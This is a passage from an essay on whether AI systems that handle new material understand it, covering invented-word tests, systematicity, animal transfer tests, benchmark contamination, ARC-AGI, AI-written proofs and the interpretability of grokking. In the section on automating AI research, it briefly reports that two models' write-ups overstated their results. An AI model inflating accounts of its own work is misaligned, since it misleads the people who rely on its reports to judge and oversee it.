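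When trained on a mixture close to natural Spanish, the networks got 43–49% of the stems right, and people got 33%. People did best on the "I" form, with 37% right against 27–29% for the subjunctive. Three of the networks did the reverse, getting 79–88% right on the subjunctive and almost none on the "I" form, and the other two did about equally well on both. The comparison is imperfect because the invented verbs contained consonant changes that don't occur in Spanish. Still, the total scores alone would not have revealed the difference.

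*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with Italian speakers who saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* ("alcoholism"), and chose which of two invented words, such as "enfi" and "mavinchi", seemed closer to it in meaning. The models agreed with individual speakers between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, mostly no better than chance. A much simpler program called fastText, which builds a word's meaning from the short strings of letters in it, agreed 66.3% of the time.

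The speakers often disagreed with each other, so even a program that always picked the most popular answer would have agreed with individuals only about 71% of the time. The experimenters had also used fastText to choose the word pairs, which probably helped it. Still, the result is a problem for treating human-like generalisation as a measure of understanding. FastText came closest to human intuitions, yet hardly anyone would say it understands more Italian than GPT-4o, one of the models it beat. The most likely explanation is that it shares one narrow trait with people, a sensitivity to what strings of letters suggest.

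### New combinations

"Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry" illustrated the kind of newness that consists in rearranging familiar parts. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn built an argument against neural networks on such pairs. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, explain it in roughly these steps:

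1. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Nobody has a mind that copes with one and is baffled by the other.
2. A system that builds its thoughts out of symbols explains this. It represents the first sentence as *I*(*a*, *b*, *c*), where *I* stands for introducing, so it already has all the parts it needs for *I*(*b*, *c*, *a*).
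3. A neural network can represent a whole sentence without representing its parts separately, so its ability to handle one sentence doesn't guarantee that it can handle the other.
4. So neural networks don't explain this feature of human thought, unless they do so by implementing a system of symbols.

Fodor and Pylyshyn called this feature systematicity. Their argument is compatible with a network *behaving* systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A speaker who stored them as a list would use the language perfectly, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker has all four sentences rather than just three. One could also design a symbol system that lacks some combinations, but only by adding a special restriction.

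Critics reply that people may be less systematic than the first step implies, and that a suitable design or suitable training might explain whatever systematicity they have. The cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni tested what networks can do in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). The paper introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump twice", which a network must translate into actions such as JUMP JUMP. When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random into training and test sets, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. They then trained networks on "jump" only by itself, but on other verbs both alone and in combinations. No network got more than 1.2% of the new commands containing "jump" right.

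Networks did much better with "turn left", reaching about 90%. But one network that could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" failed on "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person who understood the longer command but not the shorter one.

Lake and Baroni later tried to teach a network to combine words. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained it on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own rules for turning made-up words into coloured circles. This gave it practice at working out new rules from a few examples. In one task, "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "repeat the previous colour three times", so "dax fep" means three red circles. After studying 14 examples, 25 people gave exactly the right answer to new instructions 80.7% of the time. The network did so 82.4% of the time and made some of the same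 kinds of mistake, such as treating every word as the name of a colour. On the SCAN test with "jump", a version of the method cut the error rate from 99% to 0.2%.

Lake and Baroni said they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. However, the network's human-like mistakes are weak evidence that it works as people do, because the researchers trained it on such mistakes, using them as target answers about as often as people made them. A network trained only on correct answers predicted people's responses less well. So the experiment shows that an ordinary network can acquire a human bias, but not that it would develop one without being trained to.

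Lake and Baroni acknowledged that their method fails on tasks unlike those the network has practised. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, looked for those limits. Their copy of the network scored 95.2% on the standard test, but 178 of the test's 200 sets of rules used combinations of rule types that had occurred in training. As instructions grew from two words to eight, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5%. At nine words, one more than in training, it was 16.3%. Long instructions are harder for people too, so this decline alone doesn't show that the network works differently from people. The network could also apply each of two rules correctly but not one after the other, which is stronger evidence of a difference. Goodale and Mascarenhas also found that the network struggled with rules only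 slightly different from those it had practised.

Similarities in how machines and people learn may be better evidence that they work alike than matching answers are. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a network trained in a related way learned a rule-based task better when similar examples were grouped together than when they were mixed, as people do. A network could hardly pick up this pattern by copying right answers, because they don't show which order someone learned best in. But many different mechanisms might benefit from grouped examples.

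### What animal experiments can teach

Psychologists have long asked whether an animal that solves a problem has understood it or only learned which cues go with food. To find out, they often use transfer tests, in which they change the problem so that the two explanations predict different behaviour.

In 1994 Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli reported an experiment in which capuchin monkeys used a stick to push food out of a clear tube. The tube had a trap in the middle, and food pushed from the wrong end fell into it. One of the four monkeys learned to get the food out. She might have understood the trap, or she might have learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the food. The researchers then turned the tube over so that the trap was on top and harmless. She still used the farther end, which suggested that she was following the rule about distance. Erasing the scanner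 mark from a tumour image is a transfer test of the same kind.

It is harder to tell whether animals know what others can see. In experiments that Brian Hare and colleagues published in 2000, a low-ranking chimpanzee competing with a dominant one preferred food that a barrier hid from its rival. The chimpanzee may have known what its rival could see, but Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that it could instead have followed a rule about what was visible to itself, such as "avoid food when nothing stands between it and a rival's face".

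The philosopher Robert Lurz calls this the logical problem. An animal can't directly observe that another animal sees something, so it has to infer this from cues such as the direction of the other's eyes. Any behaviour we would predict if the animal makes this inference, we would also predict if it responds only to the cues. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because a critic can add each new cue to the rule the animal is supposed to be following.

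Cecilia Heyes proposed a way round the problem in 1998. A chimpanzee would try on two pairs of goggles, one see-through and one opaque, which differ on the outside only in the colour of their rims. Experimenters would then test which colour it prefers on a person it is begging from. It would never have seen how people behave in either pair, so it would have to rely on its own experience of wearing them. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues used a similar idea in 2019, with a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Some apes had learned close up that it was see-through, and others that it was opaque. When the apes watched an actor behind such a barrier, where they looked depended on what they had learned.

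A critic can still devise a rule that links an ape's own experience to what others will do. But the critic has to add another rule for each new result, while the hypothesis that apes know what others see needs no additions. That is a reason to prefer the simpler hypothesis, though it doesn't prove it. Freeborn uses the same consideration to tell a pattern from a list.

The logical problem also applies to language models, which may succeed by relying on cues in the wording of a question. Experimenters could adapt Heyes's solution by giving a model one new piece of information, then testing whether it can use that information in a way its training gave no cue for. This is harder to arrange than with apes, because experimenters can control what an ape knows about a pair of goggles but seldom know everything in a model's training text.

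### Does a machine have to make human mistakes?

In 2005, Francisco Silva and colleagues gave adult humans problems similar to the trap-tube experiment and found that they, like the monkey, often avoided a harmless trap. Nobody concluded that these people didn't understand traps, since avoiding a harmless one has no disadvantage. The monkey's failure was therefore weaker evidence of a lack of understanding than it had seemed.

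The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the mistake of judging other creatures by an exaggerated picture of human abilities "anthropofabulation". The best way to avoid it is to give people the same test. The participants in Lake and Baroni's 2023 experiment got almost a fifth of the answers wrong, so it would be unfair to demand perfection from a network before calling it systematic.

Requiring a machine to fail where people fail is a different bias. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that it is anthropocentric to deny that a machine has an ability merely because it uses a different strategy from ours. A calculator can add even though it doesn't make the carrying mistakes people make, and Block's Martians would be intelligent even if their minds worked on other principles. If understanding doesn't require a human mechanism, a mistake that people wouldn't make may count against a machine's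 understanding only if it shows that the machine has missed something about the subject. A network that can carry out "turn left twice" but not "turn left" in the same position has missed something, whereas one that prefers "pepulativeness" may just prefer different nouns from people.

This reply makes step 1 easier to satisfy but step 2 harder to support. "Whatever handles new inputs as people do understands" is appealing partly because we already know people understand, and similar effects often have similar causes. That reasoning has some force if "as people do" means with the same pattern of successes and mistakes, but the models in the invented-word experiments didn't show that pattern. If it means only "about as well as people", several of them qualified, but they may have succeeded for quite different reasons. Anyone who claims that these models understand then needs evidence that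 those reasons also amount to understanding, and knowing that people understand doesn't provide it.

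## What do tests on new material show about present systems?

Researchers test systems on new material mainly to rule out memorisation, and careful researchers also try to rule out shortcuts. What a good score shows depends on whether the material was new to the system and on what else could have produced that score.

### When is a test item new?

The developers of the tumour system could be sure that the 200 held-back images were new to it because they had set them aside themselves. This is much harder to establish for a language model trained on a large part of what people have written. Researchers call a test contaminated when its questions or answers were in the training data. This can happen without cheating, because people post exam papers and worked solutions online and developers collect web pages in bulk.

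Developers can find exact copies of test questions by searching for long strings of words that appear in both the test and the training text. Near-duplicates are harder to catch. Suppose a test question is about a train leaving Leeds at nine, and the training text contains the same problem about a bus leaving Lyon at eight. A search for matching words will miss the match, but a model that has stored the solution only needs to change the numbers.

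A system may also have learned about a type of puzzle before it is tested on a new example. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition for puzzle-solving programs, warns of "new forms of benchmark contamination". The organisers had given a Google model grids of numbers without saying that each number stood for a colour. The model still referred to the right colours in its reasoning, presumably because it had learned from published puzzles which number stood for which colour.

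Memorising published tests may have raised GPT-4's scores on them, but it can't explain the model's success on new ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes tests of whether GPT-4 could keep track of other people's beliefs. In the classic version, someone puts an object away and leaves, somebody else moves it, and the child or machine has to say where the first person will look. GPT-4 matched people on the published tests, but its training text probably included them. When researchers wrote a new set from scratch, it scored about ten percentage points below people on every task. On another set of 40 new stories, it did about as well as six-year-olds.

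Researchers have also got language models to reproduce passages of their training text word for word, though Freeborn notes that this is very rare compared with the rest of their output. He cites an experiment in which networks memorised completely random labels, while networks of the same design generalised well when the labels were real. The fact that a system can memorise is therefore poor evidence that it has done so in a particular case.

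Test scores can become less reliable when a test is reused, even if none of its questions leak. Grote and colleagues explain that the usual statistical guarantees hold only if developers never use the test data to choose between systems, so strictly a test set can be used only once. If 1,000 programs answer 20 yes-or-no questions by guessing, at least one will probably get 17 or more right. If a developer picks that program and reports its score, the score reflects only luck. The best protection is to keep the questions secret and limit how often anyone can try them.

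### Inside and outside the training data

Another way to judge newness is by distance from the training examples. A system interpolates when it answers correctly within the range of its training data and extrapolates when it does so outside that range. With its midpoint rule, LOOK-UP could interpolate at two and a half seconds but failed to extrapolate to six. Sceptics often say that neural networks only interpolate.

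In 2018 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described training a small network on the identity function, *f*(*x*) = *x*, which returns whatever number it receives. He trained it only on even numbers, and it gave correct answers for new even numbers but failed on odd ones. The numbers were in binary, where every even number ends in 0, so no correct answer in training ended in 1. Given 1111 (fifteen), a network trained this way may return 1110 (fourteen). "Copy the number" and "copy all but the last digit, then write 0" fit the training examples equally well.

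Whether the network was interpolating depends on how we describe its inputs. If we treat them as quantities, fifteen is within the range of the training data because it lies between fourteen and sixteen. But it is outside that range if we treat the inputs as strings of digits, because no training example had a 1 in the last place.

Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun used a stricter definition in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021). They counted a prediction as interpolation only if the new input lies in the convex hull of the training points, which is the set of all their weighted averages:

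*x* = *λ*₁*x*₁ + *λ*₂*x*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*x*ₙ

The weights *λ* can't be negative and must add up to 1. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched round them. An image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions, one for each pixel.

In so many dimensions, almost all new points fall outside the hull. If we draw points at random from a ball in *d* dimensions, we need roughly 2^(*d*/2)/*d* of them before a new point is likely to fall inside their hull, which is about 50 points in 20 dimensions and 11 trillion in 100. Balestriero and his colleagues concluded that in 100 or more dimensions new inputs almost never lie inside the hull, so nearly every correct answer from a modern network is an extrapolation.

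If we accept this definition of extrapolation, this refutes the claim that networks only interpolate. It gives little support to the claim that they understand, because the tumour system that relied on a scanner mark was also extrapolating in this sense.

The AI researcher François Chollet suggested in 2019 that interpolation should be judged by a lower-dimensional structure in the data, called a manifold. For example, photographs of a head turning from left to right each have thousands of pixels, but a single number, the angle of the head, accounts for most of the differences between them. A photograph at 35 degrees lies between those at 30 and 40 degrees on this manifold, although averaging those two pixel by pixel would give a double exposure. A network that has learned the manifold can handle the new photograph by interpolating along it.

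Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right. Successful predictions mostly fall outside the convex hull of the training data but close to the manifold, and networks probably do badly away from the manifold. This is hard to check for a language model, since nobody can map the structure of everything people have written. Test designers instead try to invent material unlike anything published.

### Puzzles made to be new

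Chollet's ARC-AGI is the best-known attempt to test systems on new material. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, then apply it to another grid. The organisers keep the final puzzles secret and run competition entries offline, so an entry can't look up the answers or get help from a person.

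The winning score on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was 24% in 2025. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% in the results published on 4 December 2026, and that Yi-Chia Chen's system came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that this score came from hidden puzzles.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several agents, all running on the same language model, each write and test short programs for transforming the grids. Another agent then inspects and revises their answers. Many wrong programs also fit the examples, so the system must share some of the puzzle-writers' bias towards certain rules.

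These results rule out stored answers but not practice on thousands of similar puzzles, and some of the puzzles may require little else. Faisal mentions a model trained from scratch, with only 76 million weights, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Few people would say that such a small system has much general understanding.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of simple video games with no instructions or stated goal. The player sees a grid of colours and a list of permitted actions, and has to try the actions to find out what each does and what counts as winning. ARC Prize (2026), the organisation behind the tests, says nobody can memorise the games because it keeps a set of them hidden. The lack of instructions also removes cues that a model might pick up from a question's wording. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people playing for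 the first time, and 100% means doing at least as well as the human standard on every level.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for the best AI. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July the best verified score on the hidden games was 7.78%. By December, one model had reached 100% and others had come close, using a "provider adapter" that keeps a model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next, along with the notes it saves. The standard arrangement is less generous and keeps only the notes.

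| Model | Standard arrangement | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score under the standard arrangement, at 81.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The model wrote out each game's workings as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan its moves.

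This is strong evidence that the model could learn and use the rules of an unfamiliar game. It is weaker evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar things in general, because all the games use the same kind of grid and the same basic ideas about objects and space, and developers had months to practise on the public ones.

### Altering and enlarging familiar problems

Researchers can change a problem that a system already solves instead of inventing a new one. If the system has learned the method, it should do equally well when the changes don't affect that method.

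In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 school word problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, though GPT-4o's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The researchers then added irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks lowered the worst-affected model's accuracy by about 65 percentage points and that of o1-preview, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, by about 17.

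Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in 2025 that many of the smaller losses from changing names and numbers could be due to chance, and that the new versions often contained larger numbers, which made the sums harder. The kiwi result needs a different explanation. The models may have learned from school problems to use every number in a question. Children learn this too. Around 1980, French researchers told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them worked out an age from the numbers. They could add, but they weren't thinking about the situation described. The same may be true of a model that subtracts small kiwis, which would count against its understanding of the story but not of arithmetic.

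*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on increasingly long versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. Models that reasoned step by step solved the small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, though they had room for more. Telling them the method hardly helped.

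Alex Lawsen replied that the models had to write out every move and that the longest solutions exceeded the limit on the length of their answers. He also pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution, and that the researchers had counted these as failures. When he asked models for a program to print the moves for fifteen disks, they wrote a correct one, but this is a standard textbook exercise, so they might have reproduced it from their training data.

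Rare errors can also produce a sudden collapse. If a system gets each move right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it completes *n* moves with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.999, it finishes the ten-disk puzzle about 36% of the time and the fifteen-disk puzzle practically never. A system that has the right method but makes an error about once in a thousand moves would therefore show the same pattern as one whose method works only for small towers.

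Later experiments partly separated these explanations. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), let models solve the tower in stages to get round the length limit. The models still had trouble at about eight disks, but they solved river crossings with more than a hundred pairs of travellers when a solution existed. Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), had several copies of a model vote on each move and completed a twenty-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. This shows that slips can be removed, but not that a model could have found the strategy, because the copies had been told it.

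### Easy questions, asked again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer easy questions every time. Its 544 questions are in 136 groups of four, each containing an original question and three variations with different names, details or pictures. One question shows a row of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them.

The five best models gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single tries. The main test of reliability was stricter, because a model passed a group of four questions only if it answered each one correctly in all four tries. The five best had an average pass rate of 85.8%.

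The team estimated this from six attempts at each question. If *c* of the six were right, the chance that four chosen at random were all right is

*C*(*c*, 4) / *C*(6, 4)

where *C*(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The score for the group is the product of these chances for its four questions. Suppose a model makes one mistake in its 24 attempts. Its single-try score for the group is 23/24, or 96%, but its reliability score is only 5/15, or 33%.

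If a model that was right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get sixteen answers in a row right about 61% of the time. The best models did so much more often, so their mistakes must cluster on particular questions. Even so, each of the five models got at least one right answer in every group. Nearly three-quarters of wrong answers came from questions about what was in a picture, and extra reasoning helped much less on those questions than on text.

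The exam rules out lucky wording or a lucky try as the explanation for a good score. It doesn't measure how often models fail at easy things in everyday use, because it includes only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody asked them to answer sixteen times.

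### Right definitions, wrong examples

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, including Keyon Vafa from the Manhattan study, looked for a different kind of inconsistency. They began with why exams work for people. Examiners can't test every use of a concept, so they pick a few questions that a person is unlikely to get right without understanding it. This works only because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A machine that can misunderstand in ways people don't may answer those few questions correctly and still lack the concept.

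Researchers tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. When asked to produce or edit an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they failed about 40% of the time. When asked whether something was an example of such a concept, they made a little over half as many mistakes as they would have by guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, agreed that it didn't.

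A person who can define a rhyme scheme can normally tell whether a word fits before writing it down. Definitions are also easy to memorise, since thousands of web pages repeat them, while a gap in a new poem has no published answer. The study is therefore good evidence that a correct definition shows less about a model's understanding than about a student's. It doesn't show that the models had no grasp of the concepts, because they also used them correctly much of the time. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the failure rates may be much lower today, but the warning about definitions still applies.

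### Problems that nobody had solved

A system can't copy the answer to an open problem, because there is no answer to copy. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a five-page paper by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

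Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space, which extends ordinary space to infinitely many dimensions, has an invariant subspace. This is a smaller closed subspace, other than the one containing only zero, that the operator maps into itself. Rotations are bounded linear operators, and a spinning globe's axis is an invariant subspace because the rotation maps every point on the axis to a point on the axis. Claude constructed an operator on a Hilbert space that has no invariant subspace of this kind. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

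The checkers establish that the argument is a proof, but the training text may still contain related proofs. Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed operators without invariant subspaces on other kinds of infinite-dimensional space in the 1970s and 1980s, and a system could have learned useful techniques from their papers. The proof would then be a new combination of familiar parts, which would hardly count against Claude, since human mathematicians also build on earlier work.

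The discovery might instead be the result of a vast search. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses an earlier AI result, which joined two areas of mathematics to solve a problem of Paul Erdős's. She considers that creative, but it also reminds her of a program by Douglas Lenat that produced hundreds of mathematical ideas, most of them junk, and left a person to pick the good ones. She wants to know how many wrong paths the newer system tried and how it recognised the right one.

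The system must have had some way of telling which steps were promising, because blind search alone couldn't have found the proof. Even if a proof took only 50 steps, with ten options at each, there would be 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try. The system might have a good internal model of operators and spaces, or it might recognise moves that resemble those in successful proofs. The finished proof could be the same in either case. On an ability-based account of understanding, the difference may not matter, provided that the system can also solve other problems of this kind. Someone with a model-based account would want to examine the system's internal workings to find out which method it used.

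Nobody can work out a success rate from published proofs, because companies have little reason to announce the problems their systems failed to solve. It can also be unclear how much of the work people did. Faisal describes the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the work of Levent Alpöge with Claude, and the proof alone doesn't show which of them supplied the main ideas.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one to which they had not been exposed. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 40 to 60, the models' methods would have raised it to 43 and 40.4. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models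 did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so the problem was no longer new to them.

One likely reason for the contrast with mathematics is that a proof can be checked line by line, while a training method must be tested in slow, expensive experiments with uncertain results. The human method was also a high standard, since most researchers' ideas for new methods fail too. Still, the study is evidence against any broad claim that these two models handled new problems as expert researchers do. Their inflated write-ups also suggest that they judged their own success poorly, and Sloman lists detecting errors among the requirements for using symbols with understanding.

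### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, the capacity someone has, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. Performance can understate competence, as when a student who knows the material freezes in an exam. It can also overstate competence, as when a student solves a problem by recalling a memorised solution but fails as soon as the teacher changes the problem. Mitchell calls this second case performance without competence.

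If a failure disappears when someone removes an obstacle without supplying any of the ability being tested, it was probably only a limit on performance. In July 2026 OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that they let the model keep its reasoning between moves and condense long records of play. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. The settings gave it no information about the game. A person who forgot their reasoning after each move would also do badly, but we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't understand the rules.

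Help that includes a method is harder to judge. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and plan moves with it. Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this help, and 95.35% with it and with second attempts at the games that had gone badly. The model still had to discover the rules of every game, but the researchers had told it how to look for them. As with the network that received Kepler's ellipse, some of the credit belongs to the people who supplied the method.

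Whether help is fair also depends on which capacity is being tested. In a classic test of beliefs, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person would expect chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that later researchers removed many such errors by spelling out that the person can see what is inside a transparent bag. This help is fair if the test is about tracking beliefs, because it supplies a fact about bags, but not if the test is about understanding the scene, because the model had missed something that most people would notice at once.

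A failure is better evidence of a missing capacity when it persists after such help and fits a rival explanation. Extra time or memory would not have helped Marcus's network with odd numbers, because it had learned a different rule. The visual mistakes in Kelly and colleagues' exam are less clear evidence. A model that miscounts steaming mugs may be able to count but get poor information from the picture, as a short-sighted person might.

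Successes need to be interpreted with the same care. In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse had been watching people's faces for the unconscious signals they gave when he reached the right number. Mitchell describes a similar case in which an AI system answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It still did well when researchers withheld the diagrams, because it could get the answers from the wording of the questions.

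In *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* (2026), Mitchell recommends that researchers watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in anything that speaks fluently, and that they doubt their favourite hypothesis and run control experiments against it. They should also vary the test items, investigate how a system gets its results, distinguish competence from performance, and study failures closely instead of explaining them away. Several of these principles come from research on babies and animals, which, like AI systems, can't explain their answers. Her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* quotes the psychologist Michael Frank, who compares that research to a first meeting with aliens.

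Mitchell also objects to judging systems by one task at a time. In 2016 Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists within about five years. Ten years later, AI systems beat doctors on some tests of reading scans, but there is a shortage of radiologists because the job involves much more than the tests do. Mitchell doubts that real understanding is a single thing. Chatbots can write a coherent short story and then make odd mistakes when asked about it, so she suggests that deep understanding may consist of succeeding in many such ways at once. Testing for it would mean asking a system to explain, apply, correct and extend the same piece of knowledge, and checking whether it fails at any of these.

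## What is found inside systems that generalise?

Anyone who read the code of LOOK-UP and EQUATION would see that the first contains a list and the second a formula. A neural network is harder to interpret because it contains only numbers, and mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what those numbers do. This matters here because a stored list, a shortcut and an internal model can all produce the same test score.

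### Reading a network and altering it

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. To find out whether these carry a certain piece of information, researchers train a second, much simpler program to recover it. They call this program a probe. A linear probe calculates

*w* · *x* + *b*

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights the probe has learned, and *b* is a fixed number. The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. A positive total means the feature is present, and a negative total means it is absent.

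A successful probe shows that the information is in the network, but not that the network uses it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a sceptical comparison with climate models. A well-informed observer could train a classifier to find jet streams in the numbers of a climate model that has no variable for them, but nobody would conclude from this that the model understands jet streams.

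Researchers therefore also test the effect of changing the activations. In ablation, they switch off part of the network to see what the network can no longer do. In steering or editing, they keep the input the same but alter the activations to encode something else, then check whether the output changes to match. A car's speedometer needle rises with its speed, but pushing the needle up by hand doesn't make the car go faster. If an edit does change the output, that shows the network was relying on what the researchers altered.

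### How a network stopped memorising

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that some small networks first memorise their training examples and only much later start to get new ones right. They called this grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one of the researchers discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained it to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113 (addition modulo 113). For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

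The researchers found that the network adds by turning round a circle, much as we add hours on a clock. For 55 + 71, the method works like this:

1. Each number becomes an angle, with 113 steps to a full turn. So 55 becomes 175.2° and 71 becomes 226.2°.
2. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, and combines them with formulas such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. The total is 401.4°, which is the same position as 41.4°, so going past a full turn takes care of the remainder.
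3. Each possible answer gets a score, which is the cosine of the gap between its own angle and the total. The angle for 13 is 41.4°, so the gap is zero and the score is 1, the highest possible.

On this circle, 12 and 14 would score 0.998, too close to 13's score of 1 to distinguish reliably. The network instead uses five circles whose steps are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. If we add the five scores with equal weight, 13 gets 5, while 12 and 14 each get about −2.

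Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by ablation. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five frequencies, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others.

They also found that the network mostly memorised for the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000 it built the circular method, but its results on unseen sums stayed poor, so the tests did not reveal that a general method was forming. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. Weight decay, a training rule that penalises large weights and so favours compact solutions, caused this change. Without this or a similar pressure, the networks never grokked.

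Later work has found the same method elsewhere, with some variation. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports it in a network of a different design and shows through interventions that accuracy depends on the frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce different circuits, known as the "clock" and the "pizza", and proposes that a single abstract method underlies both. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the frequencies emerge from random starting weights by a "lottery ticket" mechanism. The general idea of such a mechanism is that some weights happen to start out better placed than others.

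### A board inside an Othello player

Unlike modular addition, which has one fixed rule, a game of Othello changes with every move. Two players take turns to place discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc that was black three moves ago may be white now, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

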